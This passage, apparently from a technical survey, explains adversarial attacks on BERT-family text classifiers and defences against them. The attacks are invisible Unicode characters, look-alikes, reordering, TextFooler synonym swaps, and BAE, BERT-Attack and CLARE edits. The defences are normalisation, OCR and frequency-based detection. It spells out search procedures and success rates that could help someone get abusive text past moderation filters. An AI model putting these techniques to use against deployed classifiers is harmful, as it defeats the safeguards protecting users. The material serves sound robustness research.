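| Look-alikes (homoglyphs) | A character that has the same shape as the original but a different code | A rare token or an unknown one |
| Reordering | Control characters that make the display order differ from the stored order | Letters in the stored order, plus the control characters |
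| Deletion | An extra character followed by a backspace that erases it on screen | The extra character and the backspace |

Reordering is possible because Unicode has to support Hebrew and Arabic, which run from right to left, alongside English. In one example, the screen showed "Send money to account 1234", but the digits were stored in reverse order, and the French translation named account 4321. Boucher and colleagues give an algorithm that produces 2ⁿ⁻¹ stored versions of a string of n characters, or 512 for a ten-letter word, that all look the same.

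Deletion is the least practical of the four. Most systems don't copy erased characters to the clipboard, so the attacker has to submit the stored text directly. *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023), a later study of search engines, found that deletions left visible traces in most web browsers.

The other three classes also depend on the software, and look-alikes and invisible characters depend on the font. Some fonts draw a placeholder box for a character they lack, and *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a paper on disguising writing style, notes that some fonts and platforms expose look-alikes. *Bad Characters* bases its claim of invisibility on a widely distributed font and Unicode's list of look-alikes, and does not test it on readers. This is reasonable for edits that don't change how the text looks, because readers see no difference, and the text keeps its correct label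 for the same reason.

### The search and its results

Boucher and colleagues allowed between zero and five edits per text, where one edit is an invisible character, a look-alike, a reordering or a deletion pair. They chose the edits by differential evolution, a kind of genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a list of numbers that specify which edits to make and where. The search starts with 32 random candidates and builds a rival for each one from three others:

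new number = a + F × (b − c),

where a, b and c are the corresponding numbers in those three candidates and F is a weight between 0 and 2. The rival takes some of its numbers from this formula and the rest from the candidate it challenges. It replaces that candidate if it brings the model's output at least as close to what the attacker wants. After at most ten rounds, the search has tried about 350 versions of the text. It needs no gradients, so it works as a black-box attack.

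The test closest to sentiment classification used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to assign one of six emotions to a short text. A targeted attack with five edits succeeded up to 79.2% of the time, depending on the class of edit. That figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because the researchers targeted all six labels, including the one the text already had. If the attack always succeeded on the existing label, its success rate on the other five was about 75%.

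Invisible characters had no effect on the emotion classifier, probably because its tokenizer discards them. They also failed against a BERT model that labels names in a text.

The Bad Characters attacks worked on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which Facebook had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model gave a 99.8% probability of contradiction to the pair "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud." Adding five zero-width spaces to the first sentence cut that to 0.3%. Targeted attacks on this model succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with five edits. Hiding a classifier's confidence scores gives little protection, since attackers who could see only the predicted label still succeeded up to 79.6% of the time.

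On the same task, ten edits of this kind were about as effective as five earlier attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger. The earlier attacks have to limit their edits to keep the text readable, but an attacker can add any number of invisible characters without changing how the text looks.

Boucher and colleagues also found weaknesses in deployed moderation services. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) confirmed that invisible and look-alike characters remain intact when sent by text message and look identical on Android and iOS phones.

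### Look-alikes that readers can see

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, had already attacked language models with characters that look similar but not identical. Their program, VIPER, replaces characters at random, each with a fixed probability, and doesn't query the classifier. For example, it may change "Coffee" to "Ĉôffêê". Later comparisons of attacks call this method "Visual".

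The replacements came from three sets. The "easy" set adds one accent or similar mark to each letter. The second uses any character whose official Unicode description names the same letter, and the third uses characters that look similar as images, which can turn an "h" into a "b". Six people with native or near-native English read the altered sentences and typed what they thought the originals said. Even with 80% of characters open to change, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average in every condition. They got 75% of sentences exactly right with the easy set, against 72.5% for unaltered sentences, but they also got slightly more characters wrong, possibly because more of the easy-set sentences happened to contain quotation marks, which are easy to copy wrongly.

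Programs did much worse. With 40% of characters changed, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on kept less than 60% of their normal score. A classifier of abusive comments was the most resistant, losing 30% only when VIPER changed 90% of characters. But the classifier's score has a floor of 0.5, so its loss isn't directly comparable with theirs. VIPER might have done more damage if it had first ranked the words, as DeepWordBug does.

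The easy set and the description-based set damaged the models almost equally, though people found the easy set much easier to read. A reader recognizes "ĉ" as an accented "c", but a model that hasn't learned the connection processes it like any other unfamiliar character.

Eger and colleagues measured whether people could read the text, not whether they found it suspicious. The accents in "Ĉôffêê" are obvious, so these look-alikes are easy to detect by eye and by program.

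### Finding the edits by program

The edits in *Bad Characters* are easier for programs to detect than for people, the reverse of the usual pattern. A reader can study an edited review closely and find nothing, but a short program can list its code points and report a zero-width space, a backspace or a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. The program needs no model of the language and no access to the classifier. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues offer such a checker on a public website.

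Automatic similarity measures can also mislead here. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared documents before and after an attack that inserts zero-width characters. The two versions looked identical, but their similarity, measured by shared three-character sequences, was 0.000.

Detection is difficult because honest text also contains unusual characters. Formatting can leave invisible characters behind, and a customer may write a Greek name in an English review. A simple detector could clean each text and flag any that changed. Shill and Nandi used two tables for converting look-alikes to ordinary letters, one with 47 entries and one taken from Unicode's full list, with 1,861. The short table altered 3% of unattacked documents and the full one altered 15%, which suggests how often such a detector would raise false alarms. The short table also removed only 61.8%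 of the substituted characters, compared with 98.0% for the full one, so it would expose a document full of look-alikes but might miss a review with only one.

### Cleaning the text and what it costs

A program can convert unusual characters to ordinary ones before classification instead of flagging them. Unicode defines standard procedures for this, called normalisation forms. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in text collections, explains the two kinds of equivalence they are based on. Canonical equivalence covers different codes for the same character, such as "é" stored as one code point or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants such as the wide Latin letters in East Asian text.

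Neither kind maps a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters, so defenders also need a table of look-alikes. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which concerns classifiers that separate AI-written from human text, describes a fuller procedure that replaces look-alikes, standardises quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. The procedure worked on incoming text but was counterproductive on training data, because it removed the altered examples the model could have learned from.

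Shill and Nandi tested how well cleaning reverses the attacks on nine classifiers of the same kind. Zero-width characters made one classifier label 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written, and cleaning brought this back to 1.0%. Cleaning restored 97% of the attacked documents exactly, and all nine classifiers returned to normal performance. Look-alikes were harder to reverse. With the short table, the classifiers' detection of AI text recovered to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. The full table did no better, at 80% to 105%, and made four of the nine classifiers mislabel more human-written text as AI-written. Its entries can mix up ordinary letters, for instance by turning a look-alike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l".

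These results are encouraging, but the short table was designed around the look-alikes in the test, and all the documents were in English. A defender who doesn't know which characters to expect must choose between a short table that misses some of them and a long one that damages clean text.

The damage is greater in other languages. Converting Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin turns the Russian word "хорошо" ("good") into a mixture in which only the "ш" is still Cyrillic. A program could apply the table only to words that mix alphabets, but it would then miss a word made entirely of look-alikes. In French, stripping accents turns both "péché" (sin) and "pêche" (peach) into "peche". Deleting every invisible character breaks ordinary Persian spelling, which uses one inside words, and splits emoji such as "heart on fire", which is a heart and a flame linked by an invisible joiner.

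Eger and colleagues tried a simpler rule that replaces each non-standard character with the English letter or punctuation mark that looks most like it. It removed almost all of the easy accents and did little harm to clean English. But a rule that counts only English letters and punctuation as standard would turn a Russian or Hindi review into nonsense.

### Reading the text as an image

A program can also avoid relying on character codes by rendering the text as a reader would see it and running optical character recognition (OCR) on the image. *Bad Characters* tested this with an English-to-French translator. OCR stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. OCR also made mistakes on unaltered text, which lowered the translator's normal quality score by 6.2%. The researchers had tuned the OCR program to the font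 they rendered. A business with international customers would need an OCR program that could read every script and emoji in its reviews.

Drawing the text removes hidden differences but leaves visible ones. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *When Vision Fails* by adding up to five accent marks to each text. The score of a translator protected by OCR fell from 60.9 to 24.2, and the score of one that works directly on images of text fell from 57.9 to 24.5. For each of twelve accented sentences, between 80% and 99.5% of the 200 people surveyed still judged correctly whether it was abusive. Stripping the accents before drawing the text would counter this attack but bring back the problem with "péché" and "pêche".

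## Synonyms: TextFooler

A simple program can look for misspellings and substituted character codes, but synonyms are harder to catch this way. If an attacker changes "totally" to "fully", a spelling checker finds no errors, and a check of the code points finds only ordinary letters.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that replaces the words that matter most to a prediction with near-synonyms.

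### Ranking the words

As in the search on "I highly recommend it", the program first deletes each word in turn. A word's importance score is the drop in the correct label's probability:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Here X is the review, Y is its correct label and F_Y is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. If the deletion changes the predicted label to some other label Z, the program adds the rise in Z's probability:

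I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

Suppose deleting "wonderful" from a favourable review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.40 and makes the prediction negative. The positive probability falls by 0.55 and the negative probability rises by 0.55, so "wonderful" scores 1.10. With only two labels, the extra term never changes the order of the words, because a deletion that flips the label always lowers the original label's probability more than one that doesn't. It can change the order when there are more labels, as with news topics.

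TextFooler then takes stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", off the list, since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

### Choosing a replacement

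Starting with the highest-ranked word, the program goes through these steps:

1. It lists up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's vector.
2. It discards any that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, computes a similarity score with the Universal Sentence Encoder and discards candidates that score too low.
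4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original review and stops.
5. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label changes.

Ordinary word vectors place antonyms close together, so TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, a 2016 set adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

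The sentence check in step 3 catches words that have similar vectors but don't fit the context. Without it, the attack changed "expressive" to "diction" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive". With the check, it used "affective", which is an odd choice but still an adjective. Removing the check also made the attack stronger, cutting BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes to 6.2% instead of 11.5%.

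For this check, the published algorithm compares each candidate with the current, partly edited text rather than the original review, so several small shifts in meaning could each pass and add up to a large one.

### One review, three synonyms

Jin and colleagues give an example from Rotten Tomatoes in which TextFooler fooled an LSTM:

| Version | Text | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality. | Negative |
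| Edited | The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality. | Positive |

The attack replaced three of the twelve words, each with a word of the same part of speech. A person would still read the sentence as a complaint, so it counts as an adversarial example. But "contrived" is a common criticism of film plots and "engineered" is fairly neutral, which may be why the classifier no longer labelled the review as negative.

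### BERT's accuracy under attack

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each collection. The results for BERT were as follows:

| Reviews | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Similarity score | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
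| Yelp | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |

These accuracies correspond to attack success rates of 86.6%, 85.0% and 93.2%. The attack changed about three words in an average Rotten Tomatoes review, 13 in an IMDB review and 21 in a Yelp review. The older models did even worse than BERT. On IMDB, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

The edited reviews did not transfer well between models. When IMDB reviews fooled one classifier, the other two still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred better, but the comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues tested transfer between networks of the same kind, while Jin and colleagues tested it between different kinds.

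Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 Rotten Tomatoes reviews that the attack had edited to fool the LSTM. Two native English speakers completed each task. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the grammar of the edited reviews at 4.01 and that of the originals at 4.22. They gave the edited version the same sentiment label as the original 92% of the time. They also rated the two versions as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and their ratings averaged 0.91.

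### A second look at meaning and grammar

Morris and colleagues repeated the human evaluation but asked directly whether the edits preserved the meaning, on their scale from 1 to 5. They took 100 successful attacks from each collection and gathered ten answers per attack from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

TextFooler's edits received an average rating of 3.28, close to "not sure" and well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require. An earlier attack from 2018 that uses a genetic algorithm to search for synonym substitutions averaged 2.70.

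These ratings are much less favourable than the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported, probably in part because they asked about similarity. The studies also used different judges, and the edited reviews in the second study had fooled BERT rather than an LSTM.

Some of the edits do more than blur the meaning. These examples are all from Rotten Tomatoes:

- "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike"
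- "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals"
- "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable"

The first two edits turn praise into criticism, and the classifier changed its prediction from positive to negative. The third softens a criticism, and the prediction went from negative to positive. These new predictions are hard to call mistakes. TextFooler also replaced "impossible" with "conceivable", so counter-fitted vectors evidently don't keep all opposites apart.

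Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, a free proofreading program. In half of TextFooler's edited texts, it found more errors than in the originals. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 edited texts from the two attacks, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural (as in "a grates, lanky flick") rose from 20 to 294, and phrases such as "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328. TextFooler's part-of-speech filter checks that a verb replaces a verb, but the replacement can still have the wrong ending.

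Judges also labeled individual Rotten Tomatoes reviews as real or computer-altered. They labeled 57% of the edited reviews and 19% of the originals as altered, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Tightening the thresholds

Morris and colleagues then built an adjusted version of TextFooler that uses the same search but accepts fewer replacements. To choose a minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement, they asked people whether particular replacements would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the similarity of each pair. They set the minimum at 0.9. Jin and colleagues give the original minimum as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.

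For whole sentences, they generated edits at five similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate whether the edits preserved the meaning. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that they did. The similarity scores came from a BERT-based encoder, so they aren't on the same scale as those in the original attack. The adjusted version also rejects any replacement that LanguageTool flags as a new grammatical error.

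The table shows each measure before and after these changes, with BERT as the victim classifier:

| Measure | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 3.41 → 4.06 | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| Edits that add grammatical errors | 28.3% → 0% | 52.8% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% |
| Attack success rate | 86.6% → 10.6% | 85.0% → 13.9% | 93.2% → 5.3% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. If BERT started with the 86.0% accuracy that Jin and colleagues measured on Rotten Tomatoes, it would still classify about 77% of those reviews correctly under the adjusted attack. Judges' accuracy at telling real reviews from altered ones also fell, to 58.8%. The zeros for grammar don't show that the edits were free of errors, because the attack and the measurement both used LanguageTool, and any errors it misses would remain.

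BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films", an edit that passed all the tests.

### What fidelity costs the attacker

Most of the lost success comes from the word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time, the success rate on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 10.6% to 11.6% without the grammar check, to 28.7% without the sentence-similarity threshold, and to 52.9% without the word-similarity threshold. On Yelp, removing the word-similarity threshold raised it from 5.3% to 74.6%. The grammar check therefore hinders the attacker very little once the other two constraints are in place, but finding a word that really means the same is hard.

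A cleverer search doesn't make up for this. Morris and colleagues combined the 2018 attack's genetic algorithm with each set of constraints and tested it on Rotten Tomatoes:

| Constraints | Success with TextFooler's greedy search | Success with genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Adjusted | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Changing the search made a difference of at most four points, while changing the constraints made one of more than 80. Under equal constraints, the genetic search did better than TextFooler's, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack on IMDB in the original paper, 99.7% to 97.0%, must therefore have come from looser limits on what it could change.

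Morris and colleagues conclude that models such as BERT are fairly robust to synonym attacks that really preserve meaning and grammar. The evidence supports this for TextFooler's kind of search, but the low success rates probably understate the danger because a strict threshold discards some good edits along with the bad ones. For example, the original attack fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably accept. The adjusted attack found no successful edit to that review.

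An attacker may not need to preserve meaning so closely. Someone trying to get an abusive comment past a filter only needs readers to understand the abuse. The 92% label agreement in the first study suggests that many edits damage the meaning of a review but leave its overall opinion clear. The success rate for label-preserving edits therefore probably lies between the two sets of figures, but neither study measured it directly for BERT.

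### Substitutes tend to be rarer

Synonym attacks leave a statistical trace because the new words are usually less common than the ones they replace. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often each word appeared in the classifier's training reviews. They examined two attacks on a RoBERTa classifier: the 2018 genetic attack and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings.

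They report average log counts. In ordinary counts, a typical word that the genetic attack replaced on IMDB appeared about 665 times in the training data, and a typical substitute about 40 times. For PWWS, the figures are roughly 990 and 80.

One cause is that reviewers mostly use common words, and most synonyms of a common word are rarer than it is. When Mozes and colleagues replaced random words with random synonyms, without consulting the classifier, the typical count dropped even further, from about 2,000 to 30. The trace therefore appears even without an attempt to fool a model.

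Classifiers also handle rare words less well because they have had fewer examples to learn from. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, randomly substituted words in IMDB reviews and found that a classifier was less accurate when the new words lowered the average word frequency than when they raised it.

Lu and colleagues also analysed successful examples from six word-level attacks, including TextFooler, on film reviews and news stories. About 91% of the edited texts had a lower average word frequency than the originals, and 8% had a higher one. The average frequency of neighbouring word pairs fell in 93.5% of cases. In one review, an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning", which is more common in the training data (22 appearances against 6). But the edit produced the ungrammatical phrase "be stunning by", and neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by" appeared in the training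 data.

### Training on the substitutes

A defender can use this pattern to make the classifier more robust. Simply adding TextFooler's output to the training data has given conflicting results. Jin and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues trained five models on each dataset and found no significant change. Their models' robustness varied a lot between training runs, and they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model and happened to get a robust one.

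Lu and colleagues generated new examples throughout training instead. Their method represents each word as a weighted mixture of its synonyms' vectors and shifts the weight towards synonyms that make the text's words or word pairs rarer. The word-pair version raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler from 36.2% to 67.5%, while lowering accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than one point. Conventional training, which uses gradients to find the most damaging mixture, reached 65.0%. The attack in this test was milder than the original TextFooler, which had reduced BERT's accuracy to 13.6%, so the gain might be smaller against the original.

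### Detecting attacks by word frequency

Mozes and colleagues used this trace to build a detector called frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS). It replaces rare words in the input with common ones and checks whether the classifier's confidence in its original prediction drops sharply.

For each word whose logarithmic frequency is below a threshold δ, FGWS collects synonyms from WordNet and near neighbours from a set of word vectors. It picks the most frequent of these and substitutes it if it is more common than the original word. If X is the incoming text, X′ the version with common words, and y the label that the classifier predicts for X, the detector computes

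score = F_y(X) − F_y(X′)

and flags the text as adversarial if the score exceeds a second threshold, γ. Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the detector would flag no more than 10% of unaltered reviews in a validation set.

Their paper includes this example, in which PWWS attacked a favourable review from SST-2:

| Version | Text | RoBERTa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy | Positive, 99.9% |
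| After the attack (X) | a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy | Negative, 56.3% |
| After FGWS (X′) | a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy | Positive, 99.9% |

The detector receives only the second version of the review, for which y is "negative". Both "impertinent" and "odoriferous" are rare, and the most common words related to them happen to be "smart" and "sweet". Replacing just these two words lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.563 to 0.001, a large drop that gives a score of 0.562.

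Unaltered reviews can also contain rare words. One review in SST-2 described a "tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch" and "shore techno" to "sea music". RoBERTa's prediction then switched from negative to positive, and FGWS flagged the unaltered review as an attack.

These are the results for RoBERTa, on test sets with equal numbers of altered and unaltered reviews:

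| Attack | Reviews | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | IMDB | 81.5% | 9.3% | 0.85 |
| PWWS | IMDB | 76.4% | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Genetic | SST-2 | 57.0% | 11.4% | 0.68 |
| PWWS | SST-2 | 65.6% | 11.4% | 0.74 |

The detector did better on long reviews. But if only one IMDB review in a hundred were an attack by the genetic method, about eleven of every twelve alarms would be false. When Mozes and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate to 1% or 5%, the detector caught as few as a third of the attacks in some tests.

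FGWS can also serve as a defence, since the classifier can use the version with common words. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB from 47.7% to 80.6%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.2 points.

Mozes and colleagues did not test FGWS against TextFooler, but *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) later did. FGWS had a recall of 77.6% on IMDB and 84.2% on Yelp, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.91. This is similar to its performance against the attacks Mozes and colleagues designed it to detect.

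### When the trace disappears

FGWS fails if the substitute is common enough to stay above the frequency threshold. In one IMDB review, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", which flipped the prediction from negative to positive. "Ancient" is about 20 times rarer than "old" in the training data, but it still appears around 160 times. FGWS left the review unchanged, so the score was zero.

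An attacker who knows about FGWS could try to evade it by using only substitutes that are as common as the original words. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that it weakened the attacks considerably, because few synonyms are equally common. Requiring substitutes to preserve the meaning also weakens attacks.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested FGWS on several attacks against BERT, with the false-positive rate fixed at 10%. On IMDB, it caught 84.6% of TextFooler's adversarial examples but only 72.6% of those from the adjusted version. Yoo and colleagues attribute the difference to FGWS's reliance on rare words, which are less likely to appear under stricter constraints. The adjusted attack is thus harder to detect when it succeeds, but it seldom does, and on SST-2 it produced too few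 successful examples for Yoo and colleagues to include it.

The trace is much weaker for BAE, which takes its candidates from a masked language model instead of a list of synonyms. These candidates fit the surrounding text and are often common words. In the same experiment, FGWS caught 62.1% of BAE's edits on IMDB. On SST-2, it caught 34.7% of BAE's edits, compared with 60.8% of TextFooler's. Mosca and colleagues found an even bigger drop on Rotten Tomatoes, where FGWS caught only 18.5% of BAE's edits.

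## Words chosen by a language model: BAE and CLARE

TextFooler looks up a word's neighbours without considering the sentence around it. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym attack might replace "poor" with "broke". Their attack, also called BAE, takes its candidates from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words from the surrounding text. They used the original BERT, with no further training on reviews.

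### Hiding a word and filling the gap

BAE ranks the words as TextFooler does, by deleting each one in turn. Starting with the most important word, it goes through these steps:

1. It replaces the word with a mask, a marker that stands for a missing word.
2. BERT lists the 50 words most likely to fill the gap.
3. The program discards stop words, words of a different part of speech, and any word that brings the similarity score below 0.8. For sentiment classification it also discards antonyms, which it identifies with the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses.
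4. It tries the remaining words on the classifier and chooses among them by the same rule as TextFooler.

BAE can also put the mask beside a word, so that BERT adds a word to the text. Garg and Ramakrishnan compared four versions. BAE-R replaces words, BAE-I inserts them, BAE-R/I does one or the other at each position, and BAE-R+I does both. Each attack below made a BERT classifier label the favourable sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises" as negative:

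| Attack | Words replaced | Words inserted |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | film → flick, offers → citations, many → disparate, delights → revel | None |
| BAE-R | film → movie, many → enough | None |
| BAE-I | None | "lovely" before "film", "platform" after it, "pleasant" before "delights" |
| BAE-R+I | film → movie | "beautiful" before "movie", "pleasant" before "delights" |

TextFooler's version, "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", is barely English, while BAE-R+I's, "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", could pass as a real review. BAE-R+I's version also contains more praise than the original, so the classifier clearly made a mistake.

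The results for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, where it started with an accuracy of 85.3%, were as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success rate | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 30.7% | 64.0% | 0.90 |
| BAE-R | 44.1% | 48.3% | 0.87 |
| BAE-I | 32.1% | 62.4% | 0.96 |
| BAE-R/I | 20.3% | 76.1% | 0.94 |
| BAE-R+I | 19.2% | 77.5% | 0.92 |

Replacement alone did worse than TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT don't disturb a BERT-based classifier very much. The gain came from insertion. For 24.3% of the reviews, BAE-R failed but BAE-R/I succeeded. Their IMDB and Yelp results aren't comparable with results on full reviews, because each of those test sets consisted of 100 short sentences.

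### BERT-Attack keeps the word visible

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar attack developed at about the same time. It masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. To find replacements, though, it leaves the word in place and takes BERT's most probable predictions for that position.

BERT-Attack leaves the word it will replace visible, because many different words could fill a mask. If a mask covers "cat" in "I like the cat", then "dog" fits just as well. With "cat" still visible, BERT's predictions stay closer to it. The attack is also faster this way, because BERT processes the text once instead of once per word. Like BAE, BERT-Attack filters out stop words and, for sentiment classification, antonyms.

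In one IMDB review, BERT-Attack changed "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", and the prediction went from positive to negative. In another, replacing "story" with "plot" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Li, Ma and colleagues compared the attack with TextFooler on BERT classifiers:

| Reviews | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity score | Queries per review |
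|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 93.1% | 12.8% | 0.74 | 743 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 94.7% | 4.1% | 0.77 | 273 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 85.0% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 87.5% | 4.4% | 0.86 | 454 |

The success rates are close, but BERT-Attack changed about a third as many words on Yelp and needed far fewer queries.

### CLARE adds insertion and merging

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE, which can change the length of a text at any position. It uses a small version of RoBERTa to fill the gaps and has three operations:

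- Replace hides one word and fills the gap, as when "The movie is fantastic" becomes "The movie is amazing".
- Insert adds a mask between two words, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
- Merge hides two neighbouring words behind a single mask. In a news story, it could shorten "cybersecurity chief" to "chief". In a review, the same operation could turn "a terrible film" into "a film".

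For each operation, CLARE accepts only words that fit the gap and keep the text similar to the original. If x is the original text and x_z is the text with z in the gap, the candidates are

Z = { z : p(z | masked text) > k and similarity(x, x_z) > ℓ },

where p is the language model's probability and k and ℓ are thresholds set by the attacker. From these, CLARE picks the word that minimises F_y(x_z), the classifier's probability for the correct label.

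CLARE tries a replacement, an insertion and a merge at every position, keeps the most damaging of the three, and then applies the kept edits, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes. BAE and BERT-Attack choose a position before generating substitutes for it, so they can end up editing an important word that has no useful substitute.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran CLARE, BERT-Attack and TextFooler against BERT on SST-2 and on Yelp reviews of up to 100 words. They also added a GPT-2 filter to TextFooler to reject substitutes that don't fit the sentence. Perplexity before the attacks was 51.5 on Yelp and 99.5 on SST-2.

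| Reviews | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 0.70 |
| Yelp | TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 0.73 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.72 |
| Yelp | CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.78 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 89.8% | 14.9% | 227.7 | 0.69 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 51.7% | 18.3% | 137.5 | 0.69 |
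| SST-2 | BERT-Attack | 87.8% | 8.1% | 142.9 | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | CLARE | 97.8% | 7.5% | 137.4 | 0.75 |

Filtering TextFooler's synonyms for fluency cut its successes on Yelp by more than half. CLARE's texts were slightly more fluent than those from the filtered version of TextFooler, but CLARE succeeded more than twice as often because its candidates already fit the context.

The attacks rank differently in different papers. On Yelp, BERT-Attack was slightly ahead of TextFooler in the experiment by Li, Ma and colleagues, but five points behind it in the one by Li, Zhang and colleagues. One likely cause is that Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the same similarity test to every attack. They also kept the punctuation in the reviews because they had found that removing it made the classifier easier to fool.

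### "Good" and "bad" fill the same gap

A word can fit a gap without meaning the same as the word it replaces. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that if "good" is masked in "the food was good", BERT may predict "bad". The new sentence would be fluent, but a classifier that changed its label to negative would be right.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how often this happens. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, generated 30 candidates for each by three methods, and looked them up in WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind per list:

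| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | 1.23 | 0 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Leaving the word visible produced more synonyms, as Li, Ma and colleagues expected, but still fewer than one per list on average. (Chiang and Lee attribute the hidden-word method to BERT-Attack and the visible-word method to BAE, the reverse of what the original papers describe.) WordNet is a strict test, since it doesn't list every acceptable substitute. Antonyms look rare, but the texts were news stories, in which many important words are nouns with no opposite. Antonyms are probably more common in reviews, where the most important words are often adjectives such as "good".

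The antonym filters in BAE and BERT-Attack remove some of these words, but Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that candidates can still be antonyms or unrelated words. Many harmful substitutes aren't antonyms. BAE-R changed "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent", which is faint praise. In a favourable Yelp review, a customer wrote that having a new server "did not impact our service at all". CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance", which keeps the sentence grammatical but turns a reassurance into a mild complaint.

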